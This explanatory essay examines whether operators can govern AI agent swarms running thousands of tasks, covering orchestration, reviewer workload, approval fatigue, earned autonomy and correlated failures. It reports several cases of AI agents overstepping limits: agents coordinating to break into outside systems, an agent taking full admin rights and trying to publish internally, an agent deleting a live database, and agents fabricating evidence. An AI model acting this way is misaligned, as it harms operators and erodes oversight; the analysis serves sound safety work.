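# Whether AI systems that run thousands of tasks at once can be governed, and the limits that have been proposed

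## What it means for one AI system to run thousands of tasks

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running code or changing files. A chatbot stops after answering a question, while an agent fixing a bug opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It may work for hours before a person looks at the result. Because a model is software, a company can run as many copies as its computers can support. Each running copy is called an instance, and thousands of instances can share the same trained model.

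In 2026, AI companies began to run agents in large groups, which engineers often call swarms. The number of tasks or agents running at once is the system's concurrency, and in September 2026 OpenAI reached a concurrency of about 10,000 while working on a famous math problem. Most groups are far smaller, but many work on code, servers and accounts that people depend on, and they act faster than anyone can read a record of what they did. Whether people can govern such a system depends a good deal on what counts as one system and what governing it would require.

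### One job, from request to result

A company might use agents to maintain its cloud servers, the computers it rents in someone else's data centre. An engineer there asks an agent to find every server with an outdated version of a certain program and update the program. This agent acts as the orchestrator, the agent or program that divides a job among other agents. It lists the servers, sorts them into groups and starts a subagent for each group. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its job.

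Each subagent starts with a short written brief, a scope (the systems, data and actions its task may use) and usually a budget (a fixed allowance of money, computation, time or actions, after which the work stops). The subagents work at the same time. One finds that the update breaks the company's payment page, so it reverses the change and asks the engineer what to do. Handing a decision from an agent to a person in this way is called escalation. The other subagents finish without trouble and send summaries to the orchestrator, which merges them into a single report.

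The engineer reads perhaps a page about hundreds or thousands of actions that the engineer never saw. Most of those actions never reached the orchestrator either. In Anthropic's guide for developers, *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), each subagent works in its own context window (the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once) and returns only its distilled findings. This keeps the orchestrator's context free for the overall goal. But anything one subagent learns has to pass through the orchestrator to reach another, and Anthropic warns that critical details often go missing after several handoffs. In *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the subagents run up to 4,000 steps while the main agent oversees 15.

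Orchestrators can also direct other orchestrators. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes a swarm that the coding company Cursor built from planner agents and worker agents. Planners split a goal, repeatedly if necessary, into pieces small enough for workers to carry out. No agent both plans and writes code. Lin suspects that the swarm scales well mainly because each agent can give its whole context to one narrow task, and only secondarily because many agents work in parallel. The layers of planners make the swarm harder to supervise, because a worker's edit may be several handovers away from anything a person asked for.

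Some designs have no orchestrator. The agents read from and write to a shared store of findings, and each uses it to decide what to do next. Other designs mix the two approaches. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, the documentation for a feature of its coding product Antigravity, describes named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board, and a verifier that checks their work.

In a biology study that OpenAI announced in October 2026 with PerturbAI and Scripps Research, thousands of agents each examined how mouse brain cells responded to one genetic change and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The researchers then combined the findings into one map of genes and effects. The whole process took 32 minutes, and the researchers estimated that the same review by hand would take months to a year. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents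 to study a Parkinson-like disease*, a single agent with the largest workload cited 11 scientific references, while the distributed agents cited more than 700. Human experts who did not know which method had produced each report preferred the distributed version 75% of the time.

### Side by side, together, or merely in the same place

A headline about thousands of agents could refer to any of three situations, and they raise different problems.

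The agents often work on unrelated tasks. One person may have an agent watching a training run and another answering a question about some code, while a colleague runs a dozen more. By mid-October 2026, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices. Among the company's daily users of its coding agent Codex, the top 1% were already using more than 60 hours of agent work a day in June, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. In a large organisation this adds up to thousands of tasks, even if nobody decided on the total.

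In other cases the agents share a job, like the subagents updating servers. Some cooperate more than others. The agents in the gene study worked alone and only their results were combined, while the agents in a mathematics run may exchange messages for days.

Agents can also belong to different owners and meet on a shared system. *The Gemma Challenge and the Case for Agent Collabs* (Patiño, Tunstall and colleagues) describes one such event at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. More than 100 agents from around the world worked for six days in one workspace. They exchanged over 1,300 messages, submitted almost 500 solutions and made a Google model run five times faster. The organisers had to protect against one agent deleting everyone else's work, on purpose or by accident.

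That event had organisers, unlike the case described in Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise*, an account of agent-written contributions to a shared code project. A single request for a routine change drew proposals from 39 separate contributors. Each proposal covered one file, and all were nearly identical in structure. The project's maintainers had to review 39 submissions from strangers, whereas one owner with an orchestrator would have run the work as a single job with 39 parts.

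Control is a more useful test of what counts as one system to be governed than a shared model or a shared goal. Agents form one system when one operator, the person or organisation that runs them, decides what they may access and can stop them all. If sharing a model were the test, everyone who uses ChatGPT would be part of a single system. A test based on shared goals would miss unrelated tasks in one company, which may all run on the same model and log in with the same credentials. Those tasks can still fail together because they share a flaw, an input or a dependency, which is called common-cause failure.

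By that test, a company's unrelated tasks count as one system, and so does a job split among subagents. A shared workspace full of other people's agents contains several systems, and the host controls only the workspace. Hugging Face, for example, could shut an agent out, but only the agent's owner could turn it off. The distinction is less clear in products such as "Claw Groups", which Moonshot AI has previewed. Users bring agents from any device, running any model, and Moonshot's model assigns the work. The party that assigns a task may not be the one that can switch off the agent, and it is hard to see how either could govern the group alone.

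An operator could govern unrelated tasks separately if they reliably stayed unrelated, but they sometimes don't. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents separately on a security test, and that roughly 1,200 of them began to coordinate and went on to break into outside systems. Part of the background is that developers now train models to cooperate. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has explained that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for messaging each other. An operator who wants such agents to work independently therefore has to enforce their separation as well as assign them separate tasks.

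### How large the systems have become

In the first days of September 2026, OpenAI ran AI agents on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the solution had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and did so about 88 hours after the first agents started. While working on the problem, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens (words or pieces of words). Spread evenly over the 88 hours, that is more than eight messages and 400,000 tokens every second. Earlier, nearly 100 agents had needed some 50 hours for a related problem about the Euler equations.

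In this run, the researchers directed groups of agents rather than individual agents. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, and used Codex to pool the most useful findings across groups. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available partway through, so the agents shared the same model at any given time but not throughout the run.

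Consumers can already use a product that runs hundreds of AI agents at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the April 2026 announcement of a model that anyone can download, gives a limit of 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps, up from 100 and 1,500 for the previous model. The announcement describes the 4,000 steps as happening "simultaneously", which can't be literally right for 300 agents. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a later help page, gives the figure as "over 4,000 tool calls per task", which makes more sense as a total for the whole job, or around 13 steps per subagent. The product now runs on a newer model, Kimi K3, with the same limit of 300 subagents.

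Cursor's figure measures speed in commits, which are saved changes to code. Its swarm from early 2026 peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin reports that by July its new swarm peaked at around 1,000 a second, and that Cursor had to write its own version control system, the software that tracks these changes, because the standard one could not keep up.

That does not mean 3,600 times as much work gets done. Cursor tested both swarms by having them rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its manual. In one pair of runs, the old swarm made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Most of the old swarm's activity was waste, as its agents collided with each other's edits more than 70,000 times, and the new swarm performed better with far fewer commits.

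These numbers can't be ranked against each other because they count different things (agents at one moment, steps in one job, changes in the busiest second). They are also at the high end. The Decoder contrasts them with a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in everyday business use took ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. That finding is a year old, and it concerns how long agents run alone, not how many run at once. Still, a company with 10,000 concurrent agents is unusual, and may remain so for many kinds of work because each added agent tends to contribute less than the one before.

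### Four conditions

An operator governs a system of agents when four things are true of it.

- The system's reach is bounded. Each task has a scope, and the limit holds even if the agent tries to go past it.
- Its actions are visible. Someone can find out what an agent did and which instruction led to it, either directly or with the help of an automated monitor, which is software, often another AI model, that checks agents' actions and raises alerts.
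- People can stop it in time. The response time, from the start of a harmful action to the moment it stops, is shorter than the time the harm needs to become serious.
- Someone answers for it. An identifiable person or organisation chose to run the system, can explain that choice, and bears the consequences.

None of this requires a person to watch every action. Watching every action would fail well before a system reached thousands of tasks, because one person's span of oversight (the number of agents they can supervise effectively) is much smaller.

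The Navier–Stokes run does fairly well on this list. Its agents read from a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI reports that it isolated and monitored them. The company also put its name to the outcome. It did not say how quickly its staff could have halted 10,000 agents, but because the agents were isolated and were producing only the text of a proof, a slow stop would probably have wasted little more than computing time. Agents that maintain servers can't be isolated in the same way, because their job is to change live machines.

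The imagined company shows that one condition can be met without another. Its system runs 2,000 tasks at once. Some are unrelated chores, such as clearing a full disk, and others are parts of larger jobs, like the update that the engineer requested. Each task takes 30 actions an hour, or one every two minutes, which is slow enough for a person to follow any single task easily. Together they take 60,000 actions an hour, or 1,000 a minute. One of Moonshot AI's teams has let an agent do this type of work, handling monitoring, incident response and system operations by itself for five days.

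Suppose the company confines every task to the servers named in its brief but keeps only the summaries that the subagents send back. Its system is bounded, but the company can't see most of what it does. If a task deletes the wrong backup on a server it was allowed to use, and the summary reads "storage cleaned up", nobody will know until someone needs the backup.

Or suppose the company logs everything and has a switch that halts all 2,000 tasks at once, but has given every task access to the customer database because that was easier to set up. The switch would not recover customer records that an agent had already sent outside the company.

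When agents coordinate through a common store, there is no central coordinator whose failure would halt everything. Anthropic counts this as an advantage because the other agents carry on if one stops, but it may also make the system harder to shut down quickly. Designs in which agents react to a stream of events are similarly flexible, but Anthropic notes that it is harder to reconstruct afterwards what happened in them.

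It can be unclear who is responsible for a failure even when the technical side is sound. The company may have bought the orchestrator from one supplier and the model from another, and the engineer who wrote the original instructions may have left. After an outage, the records show exactly which action caused it, but each party can point to a decision that someone else made. Conversely, a manager may have signed for the whole system and be willing to take the blame, but that does not make anyone respond faster to an alert.

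A slow response does more harm when more tasks have gone wrong. An engineer who takes ten minutes to react lets through about five bad actions if the fault is in one task, and about 10,000 if all 2,000 tasks share it.

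## Can human attention keep up with the number of tasks?

The engineer could learn to react faster, and the company could hire more engineers. A pessimist would reply that neither helps for long. The company can double its tasks by paying for more computing power, but nobody can double an engineer's attention. The pessimist's argument has three premises:

1. The number of actions a system takes grows with the computing power behind it.
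2. The number of actions one person can judge does not.
3. An operator governs a system only if a person judges each consequential action, meaning each one that could do serious or lasting harm.

If all three are true, then past some scale nobody governs the system, unless the operator adds people as fast as it adds tasks. Few operators would do that, because they use agents to save people's time. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, oversight can cost enough to defeat the purpose of deploying agents.

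*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar case in economic terms. Agent labour is an industrial product whose supply can keep growing, but oversight comes from people and can't grow in the same way, so the share of work that anyone can verify falls towards zero.

It is hard to dispute that more computing power leads to more actions, but *consequential* actions may not grow at the same rate. Most of what Cursor's older swarm did, for instance, was waste. In the imagined cloud company, many of the 60,000 actions an hour would only read a log or check how full a disk is. If the company doubles the tasks that look after the same servers, it may add few deletions, but if it doubles the number of servers, it probably doubles the deletions too. People could still check every dangerous action even if the share of all actions they verify fell towards zero, provided that someone could tell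 which ones were dangerous.

### Counting the reviewers

If a reviewer needs one minute to judge each action, 60,000 actions an hour would occupy 1,000 reviewers working without breaks. The system also runs at night and at weekends, so the company would need about 4,200 full-time employees, each working about 40 hours a week, to keep 1,000 reviewers on duty for all 168 hours of the week.

Suppose the system escalates 1% of its actions for human review and carries out the rest without asking. That leaves 600 reviews an hour, enough to occupy ten reviewers around the clock. Covering those shifts takes about 42 employees, which a large company could afford. A single engineer on duty could review 60 actions an hour, or one in every thousand.

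These figures are on the low side. One minute is enough to see that a command deletes a backup, but perhaps not to find out whether anyone still needs it. At five minutes per review, the team needs 50 reviewers instead of ten. Escalations also tend to arrive in bunches, so a team with no spare capacity falls behind in the first busy minute and can't catch up.

The bigger difficulty is choosing the 1%, because the right 600 actions have to be picked from 60,000 and no person has looked at the other 59,400. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes oversight at this scale as a problem of allocating attention. Deciding when to escalate means weighing the delay and distraction of asking a person against the risk of an error that can't be undone, and the agent itself may have to make that judgement. An agent that has mistaken the live database for a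 test copy has no reason to escalate before deleting it, because deleting a test copy is routine.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers were asking how many machines one person can run long before language models existed. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of similar robots one operator can handle at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding robot swarms, defines fan-out using two quantities. Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with that robot.

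Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

This equals neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the operator can attend to ten others before returning to it, so the fan-out is 11.

By the same formula, one engineer could supervise all 2,000 tasks at three minutes a visit only if each task could run safely on its own for about 100 hours, or around 3,000 actions, between visits.

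Experiments with robots have mostly produced much smaller numbers. Olsen and Wood had people assign goals to simulated robots searching an area. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots began to diminish at about eight. According to other research cited in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, one operator can command between eight and twelve robots.

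The number can be lower still when each robot needs a lot of help. In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a remote robot in a simulated search-and-rescue mission while solving puzzles on the side. Fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it couldn't. By the formula, the robot took up about 43% of the person's time in the first case and 60% in the second. Both fan-out figures are estimates based on how much attention the robot demanded, not counts of robots that someone ran together.

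In an experiment in *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once as they pushed objects around in a cluttered space. Twenty scenes took at most 25 minutes of the person's time, compared with up to 100 minutes when the robots worked one after another. But the robots succeeded slightly less often, and the system spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for the person.

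In theory, one operator can supervise more robots if each robot needs less help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) recorded how often a single robot needed rescuing while it learned four manual tasks, and estimated from this that ten robots would keep one operator busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. By the fan-out formula, one operator could then handle more than 30 robots on the most demanding task and more than 100 on the least demanding. But nobody ran the ten robots together, and *Reverse to Advance* warns that an average load doesn't limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long they wait. If one faulty update made all 2,000 of the cloud company's tasks escalate at once, its ten reviewers would need more than three hours to clear the queue, however light their average load had been.

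People also seem to find larger groups of robots more tiring. In *From One to Many* (2024), participants found a task harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that oversight gets worse as one operator supervises more systems. They also report that the time available is among the strongest predictors of whether a person can take over successfully.

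The robot research is an imperfect guide to AI agents for two reasons. First, neglect time assumes that a robot left alone gets gradually worse at its job, but an agent with access to a database can work perfectly for 99 hours and then delete it in a second. Second, commanding is easier to scale than checking. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* notes that an operator who sends one command to many robots spends much less time on each, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, a large online study of swarms of simple robots, found some tasks with no plateau. The cloud engineer can likewise start hundreds of subagents with one sentence, but checking whether they all did the right thing takes more work.

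One person can oversee many more agents as the agents become more reliable, because the person judges a smaller fraction of what each agent does. The number of actions a person judges in an hour hardly changes. Fan-out therefore does little to weaken the pessimist's premise about human attention, and it helps the operator only if the operator doesn't need to judge every consequential action.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) leaves open how many AI agents an expert can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The number will depend on the field and on how serious a mistake would be.

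### What people do when they supervise agents

The reviewer calculation assumes that people exercise judgement for the whole time they spend reviewing, but evidence from people who work with AI agents suggests that they often don't.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used agents at work. The developers supervised by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it run, and most never set out to read an agent's reasoning as it worked. One who had tried to follow every step called this "not scalable if I have to move fast".

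Reviewing was more common, but the developers took shortcuts. They skimmed, treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

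The study is small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the developers were giving agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is one reason the developers felt little need to watch the agents. The study also relied on what developers said they did and didn't measure how many errors they missed. Still, the developers were experienced, could read the agents' work, and were handling far fewer than 2,000 tasks.

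Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked the user's permission before running certain commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

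Anthropic published these results while announcing that an automated check would replace most of the requests by default, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands but, as the programmer Simon Willison points out, would have let through the other 11%. The testers also worked in a test environment and had less to lose than an engineer with live servers. That might explain the low overall figure, but it less easily explains why testers did worse as sessions went on.

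At one review a minute, each of the cloud company's ten reviewers would reach their 50th request within the first hour. If they then did as badly as the testers, they would approve about 19 of every 20 dangerous actions they reviewed for the rest of the shift. Professional reviewers who do nothing else might do much better, and escalated cases should turn out to be real problems more often than routine requests do. But hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem if each of them stopped paying attention.

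Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. People who have to approve request after request stop looking closely at what they approve. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the damage can outlast a single shift, because the work of oversight wears down the skills it requires. They draw on Bainbridge (1983), who described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Some of the paper's evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it is unclear how quickly people who supervise agents lose these skills.

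People examine some decisions more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that an operator would do better to ask people a few larger questions than many small ones. However, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a command. For example, an engineer might reasonably approve a plan to delete backups older than 90 days and never see that the command deletes those older than nine days.

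Supervisors also can't rely on noticing when their attention has slipped. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, contained a defect that caused a visible failure, or contained a silent defect that the available checks didn't detect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and many who missed them were highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

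A better display may not help people oversee agents more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies on how to present the steps of an agent that operates a computer. Their new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

An earlier Anthropic study, published in February 2026, is more encouraging. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and in more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same span, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to about 9%. According to The Decoder, Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve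 each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A good supervisor might behave that way, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many problems users missed, and users can only interrupt while they are watching.

### Does a person have to judge every consequential action?

The pessimist is right that human attention doesn't grow as actions multiply, and that careful attention is scarcer than a count of working hours suggests. The weak point in the argument is the claim that an operator governs a system only by judging each consequential action.

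The journalist Timothy B. Lee disputes that claim in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. He had the usual trouble with permission requests when Claude Code kept asking to run commands he didn't understand. Approving them became annoying, so he began to give blanket permission. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors had warned of this dilemma on a larger scale in 2024, saying that organisations may have to cut back on expensive human checking or lose out to competitors that cut back. Lee thinks this warning shows "a failure of imagination", because step-by-step approval is only one way to supervise.

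People have always delegated work to others who might be careless or dishonest. A new employee gets a key to one office rather than the whole building. Software companies test proposed changes, have an experienced developer review them, release them to a small share of users first, and reverse them if something breaks. Lee argues that some of these methods suit agents better than people. An employee needs broad access to do many jobs, but a company can create a fresh copy of an agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires. A person can then discard the result if it is bad.

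This reply to the premise succeeds. No head of a large organisation judges every consequential action of its staff, yet it would be odd to conclude that large organisations are ungoverned. People can instead judge the rules for each type of work, the exceptions, and a sample of the results. That workload grows with the variety of the work more than with its volume. If the cloud company's 2,000 tasks fell into 40 types, one engineer could spend an hour a week on each type.

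Supervising agents is only partly comparable to managing employees. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes two studies of software for supervising several coding agents at once, in which six participants spontaneously compared the job to managing people. It also notes that managing people differs because it involves relationships, mutual accountability and professional development. An operator can't assume that agents will supervise themselves and one another as employees do. Employees worry about their reputations, and a colleague may ask why someone is deleting a backup, which is partly why a manager can leave employees alone.

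Lee's examples also rely on work that a person can inspect before it takes effect. A programmer can review code before it is deployed, but a maintenance agent changes live servers and is useful largely because it does so immediately. Reviewing finished work also takes attention. Lee reasonably expects programmers to spend more time on reviews as agents take over routine coding, but this saves a limited number of hours, and there may be no limit on the amount of code to review.

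#### Results that anyone can check

The need for attention would fall much further if people could check results without studying the work behind them. A mathematical proof is the ideal case. Nobody had to read the agents' messages about the Navier–Stokes problem to find out whether the proof was valid. Some server maintenance is similar, since a short program can confirm that every server has the new version of a piece of software.

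Much work is harder to check than software. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call software engineering "somewhat the exception rather than the rule", because programs can verify its outputs and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. A long-term plan has no correct answer to compare it with, and its early mistakes compound. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that human oversight is hardest to scale where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify.

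Some server maintenance tasks also take longer to check than to do. An agent can delete an old backup in a second, but checking that the deletion was right may mean asking three departments whether they will ever need the data, and one of them may give the wrong answer. Faster agents make this problem worse because they speed up the work without speeding up the checking.

A correct result can also hide what an agent did to get it. Anthropic gives two examples from its own offices that its automated check blocked. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. If these actions had gone through, the report would have been available and the billing pages would have opened,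 so someone who checked only the results might have been satisfied.

Foster distinguishes functional correctness, which is producing the right output for a given input, from behavioural correctness, which covers everything a system does over time, including whether it ever enters a forbidden state. Checking results establishes only functional correctness, so an operator who wants to rely on it needs some other assurance about what the agents accessed or changed while working. The difference mattered less for the Navier–Stokes agents, which were isolated and had few ways to cause side effects.

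#### Autonomy that an agent earns

People could also oversee agents by judging their records instead of reviewing each action. In this approach, the operator first requires approval for many actions, then drops these requirements as the agent proves reliable, but keeps them for risky or irreversible actions. Safety researchers and AI companies have widely endorsed this approach, known as graduated autonomy.

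Large systems have an advantage here, because they build up a record quickly. If *n* independent attempts have all succeeded, a standard statistical rule lets us be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The cloud system takes 180,000 actions in three hours. If all of them went well, the company could be fairly confident that the failure rate was below about one in 60,000, which is one failure an hour at that pace. By the same reasoning, the company would need about three years without a serious failure to show that such failures happen less than once a year.

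AI changes a lot in three years. OpenAI switched model versions even during the Navier–Stokes run, and one version's record may not apply to the next. A record may also not apply when the work changes. Clearing full disks 10,000 times is very little evidence of how an agent would handle a failing database.

The record is also only as reliable as the checking behind it. If an agent deletes the wrong backup and nobody notices, the deletion counts as a success. The silent defects that participants missed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues would have counted as successes too, and would have strengthened the case for giving the agent more freedom.

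People often give an agent more autonomy without consulting a record. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off. Some of these users may have had good evidence that the agent was reliable. Others probably got tired of being asked, as Lee did. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described how this usually happens: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

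An operator can correct for much of this by writing down in advance what evidence would justify removing an approval, thoroughly checking a random sample of actions, and starting again when the model changes. The statistical rule also treats every action as a separate test, which is harder to correct. 2,000 tasks that run on the same model with the same instructions may all succeed for the same reason, and a change in conditions could then make them all fail.

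## How many tasks can fail together

If all 2,000 tasks can fail for the same reason, the company can't calculate its total risk by adding up each task's risk. The sum gives the right average number of failures, but the damage also depends on how many happen at once.

### The same average, a different worst case

If a system runs tasks in batches of 2,000, and each task independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, an average of two tasks fail per batch. About one batch in seven has no failures, and about one in 22,000 has ten or more. A batch with a hundred failures would practically never happen, even with one batch a day for billions of years.

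Now suppose the tasks never fail separately but share a flaw that makes all 2,000 fail in one run out of 1,000. The average is still two failures per run, but 999 runs out of 1,000 have none. At one run a day, the company would wait almost three years, on average, before it saw a failure.

Real systems probably have some failures of each type. Reliability engineers describe the mixture with the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) defines as the fraction of a component's failures that come from events that fail the whole group. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, the engineering safety standard IEC 61508 expects a beta factor of roughly 0.5% to 5% for electronic systems that engineers have deliberately built to differ from one another. Even 5% brings back the worst case:

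| | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per run | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Runs with no failures | 14% | 15% | 99.9% |
| Runs with 100 or more failures | Practically never | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The first two columns look almost the same on an ordinary day, so the company couldn't easily tell which one described its system. If it ran the system daily and lost one entire run in 20,000, it would lose one about every 55 years. If 1,000 companies ran such systems daily, one of them would lose an entire run about every three weeks.

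Losing 2,000 tasks at once can also do far more than 1,000 times as much damage as losing two, because backups help only if something still works. Suppose the company keeps three copies of a database and a separate task looks after each copy. If the tasks fail independently, the chance of losing all three copies in one run is one in a billion. With the fully shared flaw, it is one in 1,000. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, had this kind of weakness in April 2026, because a single agent could reach both its live database and its backups. According to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*, the agent deleted the database in nine seconds, left no usable backup, and knocked systems offline for more than 30 hours.

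A flaw can matter without breaking every task. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for agents whose errors are only partly alike. If ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors, σ² is the variance of one agent's errors, and N is the number of agents, then:

Variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. If the cloud company's tasks fail independently, the number of failures per run has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A correlation of only 0.01 between task failures raises it to about 6.5.

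Correlation also makes a good record less reassuring. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a related formula from survey sampling, in which N correlated observations are worth N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.01, they can't be worth more than 100, however large N is. The company's 180,000 clean actions in three hours would then be worth about 100 independent ones. That could rule out only failure rates above roughly 3%, compared with rates above roughly one in 60,000 if all the actions were independent.

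### What the tasks have in common

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one unusual case can cause every agent built on the same model to fail, and that people may then mistake the agents' agreement for confirmation. The cloud company's tasks could also fail together if they use the same faulty document.

Their safeguards may be linked as well. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied hazard-analysis methods from older safety-critical industries to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. In their model, the people who set policy shape the agents' permissions, the code reviews and the monitoring. Under pressure to work faster, those people might grant exceptions, remove alarms that never find anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the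 volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards. A model upgrade can also suddenly weaken the monitoring if the company tuned it to the old model. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of this happens in practice.

Tasks can also come to share an error while they run. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment, AI Village, in which agents were organising an event. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them there wasn't one.

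The error spread even though those agents ran on models from several companies, which should limit the effect of a flaw in any one model. Mixing models also helps less than one might expect when agents don't communicate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI models on about 1,000 questions. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes.

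Failures may coincide partly because some problems are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson studied 27 versions of a program that people had written independently, and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate from the nine-model panel that as much as 46% of an AI reviewer's misses could be common-cause failures, even with models from seven families. They call the comparison with the engineering standard only indicative, because the panel judged text rather than auditing agents.

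Another weakness of voting is that every answer passes through the rule that combines the votes, so that rule can fail for all of them. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three different models read official web pages for nine chemicals, ten times each, and list the hazard warnings. The majority vote was wrong in one of 90 attempts, the best model alone in none, and the worst in 30. The researchers calculate that if the combining rule failed 5% of the time, most of the vote's advantage over the middle model would disappear. Nine chemicals are too few to show whether the vote or the best model is more reliable.

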